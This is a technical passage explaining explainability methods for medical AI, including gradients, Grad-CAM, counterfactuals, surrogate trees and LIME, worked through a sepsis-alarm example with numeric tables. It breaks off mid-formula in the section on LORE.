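A medical image can have hundreds of thousands of pixels, far too many for the Shapley sum, so most image explainers use gradients. Software can calculate the gradient for every pixel with one forward and one backward pass through a neural network (Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan, 2020, *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis*).

**Plain gradients** measure how fast a chosen output, such as the score for pneumonia, would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. A basic saliency map shows only the absolute size of each pixel's gradient as a colour, so readers cannot tell evidence for pneumonia from evidence against it.

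A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input at one point, not the input's share of the output. If the inputs are treated as continuous, the gradients for the sepsis patient with all three signs are 0.60 for fever, 0.50 for low blood pressure and 0 for age. They add up to 1.10, more than the patient's entire risk. If the explainer uses the yes-or-no alarm as the output instead of the risk, every gradient is zero, because a slight change in any input leaves the alarm on. A similar problem occurs when a neural network is very confident. Its score has levelled off, so the heat map is faint over the features that produced the score.

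**Integrated gradients.** This method follows the gradient all the way from a baseline to the actual input. For a baseline *x*′ and an input *x*, the score of input *i* is

(*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* (*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) d*α*

In practice, the explainer creates a series of images that fade from the baseline to the real one, calculates the gradients for each image, averages them for each pixel, and multiplies each average by that pixel's change from the baseline. For the sepsis patient and the all-zero baseline, the gradient for fever is 0.20 at the start, 0.40 halfway and 0.60 at the end, so the average is 0.40. The average is 0.30 for low blood pressure and 0 for age.

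These numbers match the Shapley shares for that baseline, but the two methods do not always agree. If a model computes *x*₁²*x*₂ and both inputs go from 0 to 1, Shapley values give each input half of the output, while integrated gradients give two thirds to *x*₁.

The baseline also matters here. Image explainers often use a black baseline, and Chen and colleagues point out that a pixel that matches the baseline cannot receive any credit. Air is dark on a chest X-ray, so a black baseline will give little credit to the dark strip of escaped air that indicates a collapsed lung, even if the model relies on it.

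**Grad-CAM** (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works on convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. It uses the last layer of these filters instead of the pixels.

1. Run the image through the network and keep the last layer's feature maps. Each is a coarse grid showing where the network responded to one learned pattern.
2. Calculate the gradient of the chosen score for every cell of a map, and average these gradients to get the map's weight.
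3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the results, cell by cell.
4. Set negative totals to zero and stretch the grid over the original image.

Suppose two maps each have four cells. The first has a weight of 0.5 and responds with 4 in the top left cell and 2 in the bottom left. The second has a weight of −0.2 and responds with 3 in the top right and 2 in the bottom left. The weighted totals are 2.0 in the top left, 0.6 in the bottom left, −0.6 in the top right and 0 in the bottom right. Negative totals are set to zero, so the heat map is brightest in the top left and doesn't show the evidence against the diagnosis in the top right.

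Real grids are larger but still coarse. A common type of network reduces a 224 by 224 pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell stands for a square 32 pixels wide. The smooth outline a doctor sees comes from stretching the grid and does not trace the edge of anything the network detected.

A hot region shows roughly where in the image the score was sensitive, by the method's own measure, but not which property of the region mattered. If a map highlights part of a lung, the model may have responded to the shadow of a disease or to a tube that doctors inserted to treat it. A cold region is also weak evidence that the model ignored something, because using a black baseline or setting some totals to zero can remove relevant regions from the map. Some maps also fail a basic check because they barely change when researchers randomise the model's weights.

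An explainer without access to gradients can still make a heat map by occlusion. It covers one patch of the image at a time in grey, runs the model again, and records how much the score drops. Singh and colleagues note that this works for any model but can take hours per image if done pixel by pixel, so researchers usually cover larger patches. Like marginal Shapley values, occlusion runs the model on inputs that don't occur naturally, such as a chest image with a grey square in it.

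Researchers use gradient methods on hospital records too. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, a study from July 2026, applied integrated gradients to patients' measurements over time, with the median of 100 randomly chosen training cases as the baseline. The scores therefore compare a patient with a typical patient in the training data, who may well be ill. The researchers also standardised the scores before showing them to clinicians, so they no longer add up to the difference in predicted risk between the patient and the baseline.

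### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it if they had earned £45,000. The applicant can learn this without seeing the bank's model. Wachter and colleagues propose such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time.

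To find a counterfactual, the explainer searches for an altered input *x*′ that stays close to the original *x* and has an output close to a target *y*′. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes these as the two parts of Wachter and colleagues' formulation. In symbols, the search minimises

*λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

where *d* is a measure of distance and *λ* sets how much hitting the target matters. For the patient with all three signs, let the target be a risk of 0.10 and the distance be the number of inputs changed.

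| Altered patient | Risk | Squared gap from target | Inputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Without fever | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Without low blood pressure | 0.30 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Without either | 0.10 | 0 | 2 |

If *λ* is below about 2, the search changes nothing and so provides no explanation. Between about 2 and 100 it removes the fever, and above 100 it removes both signs. The explainer therefore has to raise *λ* far enough to reverse the decision.

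Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, describe a simpler rule, which is to take the nearest input that the model puts in the opposite class. Under this rule, removing the fever and removing the low blood pressure tie, because either change silences the alarm. A doctor who saw only one of these counterfactuals could easily conclude that the other sign didn't matter. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals in many situations, and the sepsis alarm is one of them.

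The nearest counterfactual may also be impossible. If the search treats the alarm's inputs as continuous and measures straight-line distance, it will return a patient with values of about two thirds for fever and three quarters for low blood pressure. Restricting each input to 0 or 1 solves the problem here, but there is no such simple rule for brain scans, and *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* says the method's main limitation is the difficulty of generating realistic counterfactuals.

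A more serious problem in medicine is that changing an input is different from treating a patient. If a nurse gives the sepsis patient paracetamol, the temperature falls, the fever input changes from 1 to 0, the predicted risk drops to 0.20 and the alarm stops, but the infection is still there. The counterfactual was correct about the alarm, but anyone who followed it as medical advice would have hidden a warning sign. Wachter and colleagues say explicitly that their counterfactual statements require no knowledge of causes in the world. Their definition also keeps every other input constant, whereas treatments rarely change only one.

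Some published examples do not clearly separate what would change the model's prediction from what would change the patient's outcome. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* presents a method that looks for the smallest change to a patient's data that lengthens the predicted survival time by a chosen amount. In its example, a treatment is said to have failed because the dose was one tablet rather than three. The model may only have learned that patients on three tablets lived longer, perhaps because doctors gave the higher dose to patients strong enough to tolerate it.

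Explainers can restrict the search for counterfactuals to inputs that a person can change. Jeyasothy and colleagues add a penalty for changes to inputs that the user doesn't know about, so a patient at risk of diabetes might hear about exercise and weight instead of grams of blood sugar per litre. This makes the explanation easier to act on, but whether running 30 more minutes a day would lower that patient's risk is still a medical question.

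Recent studies often use DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which returns several counterfactuals and lets the user limit how far each input can change. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, from July 2026, used it to find which changes in blood markers would turn a prediction of cirrhosis into one of good health. The limits kept the markers within permitted ranges, but according to the paper, clinical validation of such ranges is still an open problem. Cirrhosis is scarring of the liver, and better blood results alone would not remove the scars. In *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease*, one counterfactual moved a patient from low to high risk by making the patient older. This helps show where the model separates low from high risk, but no one can act on a change in age.

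### Similar past cases

Doctors often reason from patients they have seen before, and an explainer can imitate this by retrieving stored cases. It measures the distance between the new patient and each record in a fixed log of the black box's past decisions, then shows the closest records with their outputs. The explainer needs only this log, so it does not have to query the model or use its gradients.

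Which records are closest depends on the measure of distance. Suppose a new patient has all three signs used as inputs, and the log has one record of every other combination. If every input counts equally, three records tie for closest, each differing from the patient in one input.

| Stored patient | Alarm | Distance if all inputs count equally | Distance weighted by Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
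| Fever and low blood pressure, 70 or under | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Fever, over 70 | no | 1 | 0.30 |
| Low blood pressure, over 70 | no | 1 | 0.40 |

When all inputs are weighted equally, two of the three most similar patients did not set off the alarm, which makes the new patient's alarm look like a mistake. Weighting the inputs by their Shapley shares against the all-zero baseline makes the younger patient with both signs an exact match, and that case supports the alarm. But finding the right case required first working out which inputs matter to the alarm, so the retrieved patient illustrates an explanation that another method had already supplied.

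Muralidharan and colleagues describe a version that makes this step explicit. The secondary AI groups the training data by the parameters that contributed to the recommendation, then presents a representative member of the new patient's group. If it uses the wrong parameters, it will still present a real patient, so the doctor will have little reason to doubt the comparison.

Close matches also get harder to find as inputs become more numerous and precise. Chen and colleagues discuss this problem for conditional Shapley values, which rely on matching records. For example, very few people are exactly 5.879 feet tall, so the explainer has to match people within a range of heights, and the right range is not obvious. In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) found that researchers still lacked quantitative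 measures for judging example-based explanations.

As with surrogates, a record retrieved to explain the alarm should show the alarm's output, not what happened to the patient. But a doctor deciding whether to order tests may find it more useful to see a similar patient whose sepsis the alarm missed.

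## Surrogate models that copy a whole black box

A global surrogate is a readable copy of the whole black box, so unlike an attached explainer, it could make the decisions itself. A hospital could print a surrogate of the sepsis alarm on one page for staff to read instead of the alarm's secret formula.

Let *b* be the black box, *x*₁, …, *xₙ* the records and *C* a class of readable models, such as decision trees. The global surrogate is the member *c* of *C* that minimises

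(1/*n*) Σ *S*(*c*(*xᵢ*), *b*(*xᵢ*)) + *p* × size(*c*)

For yes-or-no outputs, *S* is 0 when the two models agree on a record and 1 when they differ, so the first term is 1 minus the fidelity. The second term adds a penalty *p* for each unit of size, such as a condition in a rule or a leaf of a tree. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) leaves out this penalty and limits size through the choice of *C*, for example by allowing only trees of depth 3.

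### Fidelity when alarms are rare

Suppose the hospital has logged 1,000 patients. Of these, 100 had fever and low blood pressure, 50 had low blood pressure only, 250 had fever only and 600 had neither. The alarm went off only for the 100 patients with both signs.

The rule "alarm if low blood pressure" matches the alarm on 100 + 250 + 600 = 950 patients, a fidelity of 95 per cent. But a surrogate that never sounds the alarm has a fidelity of 90 per cent, so the low-pressure rule is only halfway between a useless copy and a perfect one. It also leaves out fever, although no patient without fever has ever set off the alarm. A nurse who relied on the rule would expect 150 alarms, but only 100 would sound.

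| Surrogate | Conditions | Fidelity | Alarms it reproduces | Silences it reproduces | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alarm | 0 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Alarm if fever | 1 | 75% | 100% | 72% | 0.34 |
| Alarm if low blood pressure | 1 | 95% | 100% | 94% | 0.77 |
| Alarm if fever and low blood pressure | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The rule "alarm if fever" does worse than never sounding the alarm, even though the alarm requires fever just as much as it requires low blood pressure. This result comes from the mix of patients rather than the alarm's formula, because fever with normal blood pressure is five times as common in this log as low blood pressure without fever.

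A fidelity score therefore needs a reference point, and the simplest is the score of a surrogate that always gives the most common output. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) often report fidelity separately for the two kinds of output, as in the table's fourth and fifth columns. The separate scores show that "never alarm" matches none of the black box's alarms.

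Kappa, in the last column, corrects for agreement by chance. The alarm goes off for 10 per cent of patients and the low-pressure rule for 15 per cent, so two unrelated models with those rates would agree on 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.85 = 78 per cent of patients. The rule's kappa is (0.95 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.77. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes a kappa of at least 0.8 among its four criteria for a faithful surrogate. The low-pressure rule would narrowly fail that criterion, even though it agrees with the alarm on 95 per cent of patients.

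If the surrogate is a tree, *ReasonX* gives each leaf its own fidelity. The leaf for normal blood pressure would have a fidelity of 100 per cent and the leaf for low blood pressure 67 per cent. These figures are more useful on a ward than the overall fidelity, because staff can see from them that the surrogate is unreliable for the patients it predicts will trigger an alarm.

The size penalty makes rare decisions even harder to capture. Moving from "never alarm" to the rule that uses only low blood pressure adds one condition and 5 points of fidelity, and so does moving from that rule to the exact rule, which uses both signs. The exact rule therefore scores highest when *p* is below 0.05, and "never alarm" scores highest when it is above. The low-pressure rule is the best choice under a hard limit of one condition, but no value of *p* makes it the only top scorer.

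### From rule extraction to TREPAN

Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks by the late 1980s. Many early methods required a special kind of network or special training. Others accepted ordinary networks but treated each internal unit as an on-off switch and wrote out rules of the form "if A and B and C". Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, report that such rule sets were typically far too complex to understand. Their algorithm, TREPAN, learns about the network only by querying it, so it would work on other black boxes too.

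Each test in a tree divides the records, so all tree-learning algorithms have to choose the tests near the bottom using very few of them. TREPAN solves this problem by generating extra cases for the sparse branches and querying the black box about them.

1. Label every training record with the network's output, and start with a tree that is a single leaf.
2. Pick the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the leaf. This is where a split could fix the most disagreements.
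3. If the leaf holds too few records, invent more. Each invented case must satisfy all the tests on the path to the leaf, and TREPAN draws its other values at random from the training data, one input at a time. The network labels each case.
4. Find the test on one input that best separates the network's outputs, then try to improve it by turning it into a test of the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions".
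5. Stop splitting a leaf once further queries show, with high confidence, that nearly all its cases get the same output. Stop altogether when the tree reaches its size limit.

Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 cases for each split and allowed at most 15 tests. The hospital's log has 1,000 records, enough for the first split, and the best single test is low blood pressure. The leaf for normal blood pressure then scores 0.85 × 0 = 0, because the alarm is always silent there. The leaf for low blood pressure scores 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.05. Without step 4, TREPAN would therefore split that leaf next, generating 850 more patients with low blood pressure and finding that fever separates them perfectly. With step 4, it would finish sooner, because it would extend the first test to "at least two of: low blood pressure, fever".

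Drawing each input separately can produce unrealistic patients. About 35 per cent of the invented patients with low blood pressure would have a fever, compared with two thirds of the real ones, and with real hospital data some invented patients would be impossible. But in the earlier log, where fever and age over 70 always coincided, drawing them separately would add the missing younger patients with fever, making it possible to distinguish the effects of the two inputs.

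Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets. On records of 303 people examined for heart disease, the network was right 84.5 per cent of the time, the TREPAN tree 81.8 per cent, and a tree trained on the true diagnoses by a standard algorithm 71.0 per cent. The TREPAN tree agreed with the network on 94.1 per cent of test cases. Agreement was lower on the task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. The TREPAN tree gave the correct answer in 87.6 per cent of those cases but agreed with the network in only 85.7 per cent.

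### Model extraction

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) keep TREPAN's central idea of querying the black box at each leaf but invent the cases differently. They first fit a mixture of bell curves to the training data, in effect describing the patients as several overlapping groups, each with its own typical values. The invented patients therefore keep some of the correlations between inputs that TREPAN loses.

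The algorithm generates cases for a leaf by cutting the bell curves off at the leaf's limits and drawing directly from what remains. The older born-again trees of Breiman and Shang instead draw cases from the whole population and discard those that do not belong in the leaf. If one patient in 1,000 reaches a leaf, that method discards 999 cases for each one it keeps.

The algorithm measures how mixed the black box's outputs are in a leaf by

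*H* = Pr(leaf) × (1 − Σ *q*²)

where Pr(leaf) is the probability that a case reaches the leaf, and the sum runs over the share *q* of each output there. It then makes the split that reduces the total of *H* the most. With the sepsis log as the distribution, the total starts at 1 − 0.1² − 0.9² = 0.18. Splitting on low blood pressure reduces it to 0.067, while splitting on fever reduces it only to 0.143. The tree therefore asks about blood pressure first and about fever second, and the total falls to zero.

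Bastani and colleagues prove that with enough queries, the extracted tree almost always gives the same outputs as the tree the same procedure would build from unlimited data. Enough queries therefore make sampling error negligible, but a tree of that size may still not match the black box.

In 12 comparisons on smaller problems, the method's fidelity was better than that of CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm that used only the existing records. The margin was sometimes wide, such as 0.900 against 0.818 for a model of prostate cancer, and sometimes negligible. (These figures are F1 scores, which balance false alarms against misses and reach 1 for a perfect copy.)

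The main application was a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, trained to predict diabetes from 384 features of patients' records. One branch of the extracted tree covered patients over 50 with high cholesterol. Among them, the tree predicted a low risk for anyone with one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested this was because these patients had probably seen a doctor in the past year, who may have advised them on how to avoid diabetes. A clinic that used the forest to allocate preventive care might then withdraw that care from people whose risk was low because they had received it.

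Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the effect was present in both the data and the forest, so the copying had not introduced it. The features in that branch mattered only for one group of patients, so none was among the forest's 40 most influential, and a chart of average importance would not have shown them. The forest was a poor predictor, though, with an F1 score of 0.24 against the true diagnoses.

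The researchers also asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to answer questions about the tree and about a rule list that copied the same forest. On a question about which parts of the model applied to patients taking arthritis medication, 91 per cent answered correctly with the tree and 65 per cent with the rule list. The tree was larger than the rule list, so size is an imperfect guide to how readable a surrogate is.

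### Size against fidelity

The best fidelity available at each size forms what Poyiadzi and colleagues call a Pareto frontier, along which fidelity can increase only if complexity does too. In their toy example, a tree with seven leaves agrees with the black box on 92 per cent of inputs. They point out that a user who needs the surrogate for only part of the input space can get a better trade-off between fidelity and complexity.

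A surrogate tree can be too large for a person to follow, even if verification software can still work through it. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) copies neural networks that control cooperating agents by fitting a separate tree to each agent's network, using 100,000 recorded decisions. Trees of depth 15 have about 1,800 tests each, and trees of depth 20 have about 4,200.

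A larger surrogate does not always match the black box more closely. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a neural network that switches connections in a power grid. A single tree with 100 leaves matched the network's first choice in 78.3 per cent of test situations, while a forest with 190,628 nodes matched it in 63.3 per cent. When the comparison covered the top three choices, the tree's agreement was 99.9 per cent. Whether 78.3 per cent is good enough depends on how much the network's first choice matters compared with its second, which a fidelity score does not measure.

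TREPAN and model extraction choose one test at a time and never revise it, so they may miss the best tree of a given size. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that exact solvers, which search for the best possible small tree or rule list, could also build surrogates if researchers gave them the black box's outputs instead of the true labels. The survey also describes a 2020 method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns any random forest or boosted-tree model into the smallest single tree that gives the same output for every input. In principle, such a tree exists for Epic's second sepsis model, but even the smallest exact tree may be enormous. Even checking whether a given tree is equivalent to a forest is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

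### Equal fidelity, different structure

Two surrogates can have the same fidelity and give different accounts of the black box. Suppose that half of the 100 logged patients with both signs are over 70. The rule "alarm if fever, low blood pressure and over 70" then misses 50 alarms and is right about everyone else. Its fidelity is 95 per cent, the same as for "alarm if low blood pressure". The first rule adds age, which the alarm ignores, while the second omits fever, which the alarm uses, and no patient is misclassified by both.

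Trees that copy a model perfectly can still differ in structure. A tree can test blood pressure first and then fever, or the reverse, and reproduce every alarm either way. In this case the order reflects how many patients on the ward have each sign, because the alarm gives neither sign priority. People often take the test at the top of a tree to be the most important one, which would be a mistake here.

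Bastani and colleagues measured this instability by extracting ten trees from the diabetes forest and comparing them in pairs. With 2,000 queries for each split, 52 per cent of the tests in corresponding positions were identical, and with 20,000 queries the figure rose to 67 per cent. The figures for the born-again method were 22 and 25 per cent. Even with 20,000 queries, a third of the tests depended on which random cases the algorithm drew. Extracting several trees and trusting only the tests that recur is an easy precaution.

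### Mimic learning in intensive care

An early medical use of surrogates aimed instead for a readable model that predicted as well as a neural network. In *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*, Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2015) applied a method they called interpretable mimic learning to the records of 398 patients in paediatric intensive care.

In this method, a neural network (the teacher) learns from patients' records and outcomes, such as whether a child died. A gradient-boosted tree model (the student) receives the same records but learns to reproduce the teacher's scores. A score carries more information than an outcome. For example, the network may give one child a 45 per cent risk of death and another 2 per cent, even though both survived. In a variant, a simple classifier turns the activity of the network's last internal layer into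 scores, and the student learns to reproduce those instead.

The team first applied for a patent in December 2016. The granted version, *Interpretable deep learning framework for mining and predictive modeling* (Liu, Che and Purushotham, 2021), includes results for predicting death, measured as the probability that a child who died had a higher score than one who survived.

| Model | What it learned from | Score |
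|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | Outcomes | 0.602 |
| Boosted trees | Outcomes | 0.720 |
| Best neural network | Outcomes | 0.781 |
| Best mimic (boosted trees) | The network's scores | 0.790 |

The mimic's lead over the network means little because it is well within the stated margin of about 0.03. Its 0.07 lead over boosted trees trained on the outcomes is more interesting, since both are the same type of model with the same inputs. A plausible reason for this larger lead is that the network's scores smooth out some of the chance variation in which patients survived, which matters a great deal with only 398 patients.

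The result is less convincing as an explanation of the network. These scores compare the mimic's predictions with what happened to the children, so they measure accuracy rather than fidelity to the network. The mimic is also hard to read, since it is the same kind of model as the second version of Epic's sepsis alarm. Che and colleagues interpreted it with importance scores, partial dependence plots and drawings of two individual trees, in effect attaching explainers to the surrogate. Clinicians could have read single-tree mimics directly, but these predicted less well in the experiments.

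The most important features also differed depending on which network the student had copied. This is expected of faithful copies if the networks relied on different features, but it means a doctor should not treat any one list as a finding about the illness.

### Copying the model or fitting the data

Trees are poor at representing smooth trends, so researchers also use additive models as surrogates. The simplest version for the sepsis alarm is a weighted sum of the two signs. Fitted to the alarm's scores on the 1,000 patients, it is roughly

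risk = 0.08 + 0.26*F* + 0.34*L*

This surrogate accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in the scores and reproduces every alarm at the threshold of 0.5. But it gives patients with low blood pressure alone a risk of 0.42 and patients with fever alone 0.34, while the real figures are 0.20 and 0.30, so it wrongly ranks low blood pressure above fever. Because it has no term for the combination of the two signs, it attributes most of the combination's effect to low blood pressure, which usually occurs with fever in this log.

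A surrogate may copy a black box closely and still miss the predictive advantage that made the black box worth using. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measured how well linear surrogates fitted the outputs of neural networks on several prediction tasks. Some surrogates with high fidelity failed to recover the networks' advantage over simpler models, and in several cases they predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data. A hospital could use such a surrogate to describe what its network does on most patients, but not to explain why the network outperforms a simpler model.

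Adding interaction terms fixes the sepsis surrogate, but someone has to choose them, and even nine inputs have 36 possible pairs and 84 possible triples. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) choose the terms using TabPFN, a large network pretrained on synthetic tables of data. Their method, TabDistill, masks different combinations of TabPFN's inputs, finds which groups of inputs jointly affect its predictions, and puts the most frequent groups into an additive model.

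Across 79 small datasets, the additive models predicted better on average with these interactions than with those chosen by the standard method. Among nine methods, the models with these interactions had an average rank of 3.5, compared with 4.6 for the standard method, on numerical predictions and 3.1, compared with 3.8, on classification. On one collection of numerical problems, they also ranked ahead of XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, but behind TabPFN itself.

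However, TabDistill copies only the list of interactions from TabPFN. It fits the final model to the true answers rather than to TabPFN's outputs, so the result is a readable predictor but can't serve as an explanation of TabPFN. Jia and colleagues accurately present it as a way to build better interpretable models.

Training a surrogate on the true labels causes more trouble when the aim is to explain the black box. *Interpreting Black-box Machine Learning Models for High Dimensional Datasets* (Karim, Shajalal and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network to pick the most important features from datasets with up to 20,531 features, then trains a tree-based model on those it picks. The tree-based model is meant to approximate the network, but the published algorithm trains it on the true labels. Like the tree fitted to sepsis outcomes, it may therefore predict well without copying the network's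 mistakes.

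## Surrogate models that copy a black box around one case

A local surrogate has to match the black box only near a single case, which is often much easier than matching it for every patient. A short enough piece of a curve is nearly straight, and a model with hundreds of inputs may depend on only two or three of them for patients similar to the one in question. But a local surrogate also describes fewer people, and one that was perfect for a single patient and nobody else would be of little use. Poyiadzi and colleagues call the size of the region a surrogate describes its coverage, and treat it as a third quantity to trade off against fidelity and complexity.

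### LIME: a weighted linear copy

The best-known local surrogate is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for any classifier that accepts queries. For a black box *b* and a case *x*, LIME looks for the readable model *c* that minimises

Σ *π*(*z*) [*b*(*z*) − *c*(*z*′)]² + Ω(*c*), where *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / *σ*²)

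Each *z* is a perturbation, an altered copy of *x*, and *z*′ is the same perturbation written as yes-or-no components that a person can read. The weight *π*(*z*) shrinks as the distance *D* from *x* grows. The kernel width *σ* sets how quickly the weight shrinks, and so how large the neighbourhood is. The term Ω penalises complexity, in practice by limiting how many components the explanation may mention.

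1. Break the case into readable components, such as the words of a text, the patches of a picture or the ranges of a measurement.
2. Make perturbations by switching some components off at random.
3. Query the black box about each perturbation.
4. Weight each answer by how close the perturbation is to the case.
5. Choose a few components with the lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and fit their coefficients by weighted least squares.
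6. Read the coefficients as the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues first tried LIME on models whose reasons they already knew. They trained readable classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words for any review, and LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words. They then trained a deliberately bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, ten trusted the model. Only three trusted it after they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cause of the predictions rose from 12 to 25.

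This method easily reveals a model's reliance on snow because snow occupies a patch of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", since the tone covers the whole picture. A linear copy can also fail when the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the case.

### Weighting the sepsis patients

The sepsis alarm has only eight possible patients, so nothing needs to be sampled. Take the patient with fever, low blood pressure and age over 70, whose risk is 0.80. If all eight count equally, the best linear copy is

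risk = 0.40*F* + 0.30*L*

with nothing for age. It predicts 0.70 for this patient, and it is out by 0.10 for the other seven too. It is too low for patients with both signs or neither, and too high for patients with one.

Patients who resemble this one now get larger weights. Each changed input multiplies a patient's weight by the same factor, so a factor of 0.25 gives a patient with two changes a weight of 0.0625.

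| Factor for each changed input | Fever | Low blood pressure | Prediction for this patient (true risk 0.80) | Prediction for a patient with neither sign (true risk 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all equal) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | −0.16 |
| Close to 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.30 |

The coefficient for fever is a weighted average of its effect at normal blood pressure (0.20) and its effect at low blood pressure (0.60). As the neighbourhood narrows, patients with low blood pressure get most of the weight. In this example, the coefficients from the wide neighbourhood equal the Shapley shares against the all-zero baseline, and those from the narrow neighbourhood equal the gradients.

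The narrow copy matches the black box exactly for the patient, but it predicts an impossible negative risk for anyone with neither sign. This does no harm if nobody applies the copy to such patients, but a bar chart of its coefficients doesn't show where it stops working.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analysed the default settings of the standard LIME software for tables of data. For each changed input, the software multiplies the weight by exp(−1/(1.5*d*)), where *d* is the number of inputs. For the alarm, that factor is 0.80, as in the second row of the table. However many inputs a model has, a perturbation that changes all of them keeps 51 per cent of the full weight. The default explanation is therefore less local than LIME's name suggests and depends heavily on patients quite unlike this one.

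The software also cuts each continuous measurement into quarters, so an input counts as "changed" only if it moves to a different quarter. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, given enough samples, the coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the true ones, and an input that the black box ignores gets zero. But the explanation depends only on which quarters the patient's values fall in. Two patients whose values fall in the same quarters get the same coefficients, even if the black box gives them very different scores. A tiny change that takes a patient across a boundary can produce a very different explanation. Models that split the inputs into regions, such as decision trees, can also cause misleading artefacts.

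### The width of the neighbourhood

A wider neighbourhood can even reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose another alarm treats both fever and an unusually low temperature as danger signs. For a patient at 35.5°C, a higher temperature lowers the risk in a narrow copy, but may raise it in a wide copy that includes all the feverish patients. When Poyiadzi and colleagues copied a small neural network around one point, one of the two coefficients went from positive to negative as they shrank the radius.

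LIME's explanations depend most on kernel width near the decision boundary. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) illustrates this with a model in which one class forms a strip between two regions of the other. Deep inside a region, LIME gives the same explanation with a narrow or a wide kernel, but near the strip's edge the two explanations differ significantly. This matters in medicine because explanations are often most important for borderline patients.

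The statement "fever adds 0.60" is therefore incomplete without the qualifier "among patients almost identical to this one". A LIME chart that omits the width is incomplete in the same way. Researchers have not agreed on how to choose the width. *BayLIME* (2020) reports that no effective method exists for finding the best setting, and *Green LIME* (2025) still describes the question as open.

The main drawback of a very narrow kernel is that too few random perturbations fall close to the case. Suppose a model has 20 yes-or-no inputs and the explainer sets each one at random with even odds. Only about one perturbation in 50,000 will differ from the patient in at most one input. A typical run uses 5,000 perturbations, so a narrow kernel gives nearly all of them almost no weight, and the coefficients depend on the few that happen to be closest to the patient. A second run draws different perturbations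 and can return a different explanation. *GLIME* (2023) confirms that the weighting contributes to this instability when the kernel is narrow. It draws the perturbations close to the case instead, which gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples.

*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) found that widening the kernel made repeated runs agree more but made the linear copy fit the black box less well. In its method, the user sets a minimum quality of fit, and the software searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. The paper tested this on a model that predicts death over 20 years from the records of 14,407 people. With the fit set at about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect, an extra year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 points for a 49-year-old. The two people also needed different kernel widths, which is an argument against any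 single default. On a toy problem with one input, the search took 60 trial widths to explain one prediction.

Visani and colleagues also object to the penalty that LIME's software puts on large coefficients. Such penalties help when data are noisy, but a black box's outputs contain no noise. In a narrow neighbourhood, the weights are so small that the penalty pushes every coefficient towards zero. A user could then conclude that no feature mattered much to the prediction. But Garreau and von Luxburg found that the penalty makes virtually no difference at the default neighbourhood width.

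### LORE: a tree with counterfactual rules

LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explanations) looks for the boundary where the black box changes its decision, whereas LIME scatters its perturbations without regard to it. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) build the neighbourhood with a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on evolution. The algorithm begins with many copies of the case. In each of ten generations, it swaps values between pairs of copies, replaces some values at random and favours the copies with the highest fitness.

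The algorithm runs twice. In one run, the fitness of a candidate *z* is

[1 if *b*(*z*) = *b*(*x*)] + (1 − *d*(*x*, *z*)) − [1 if *z* = *x*]

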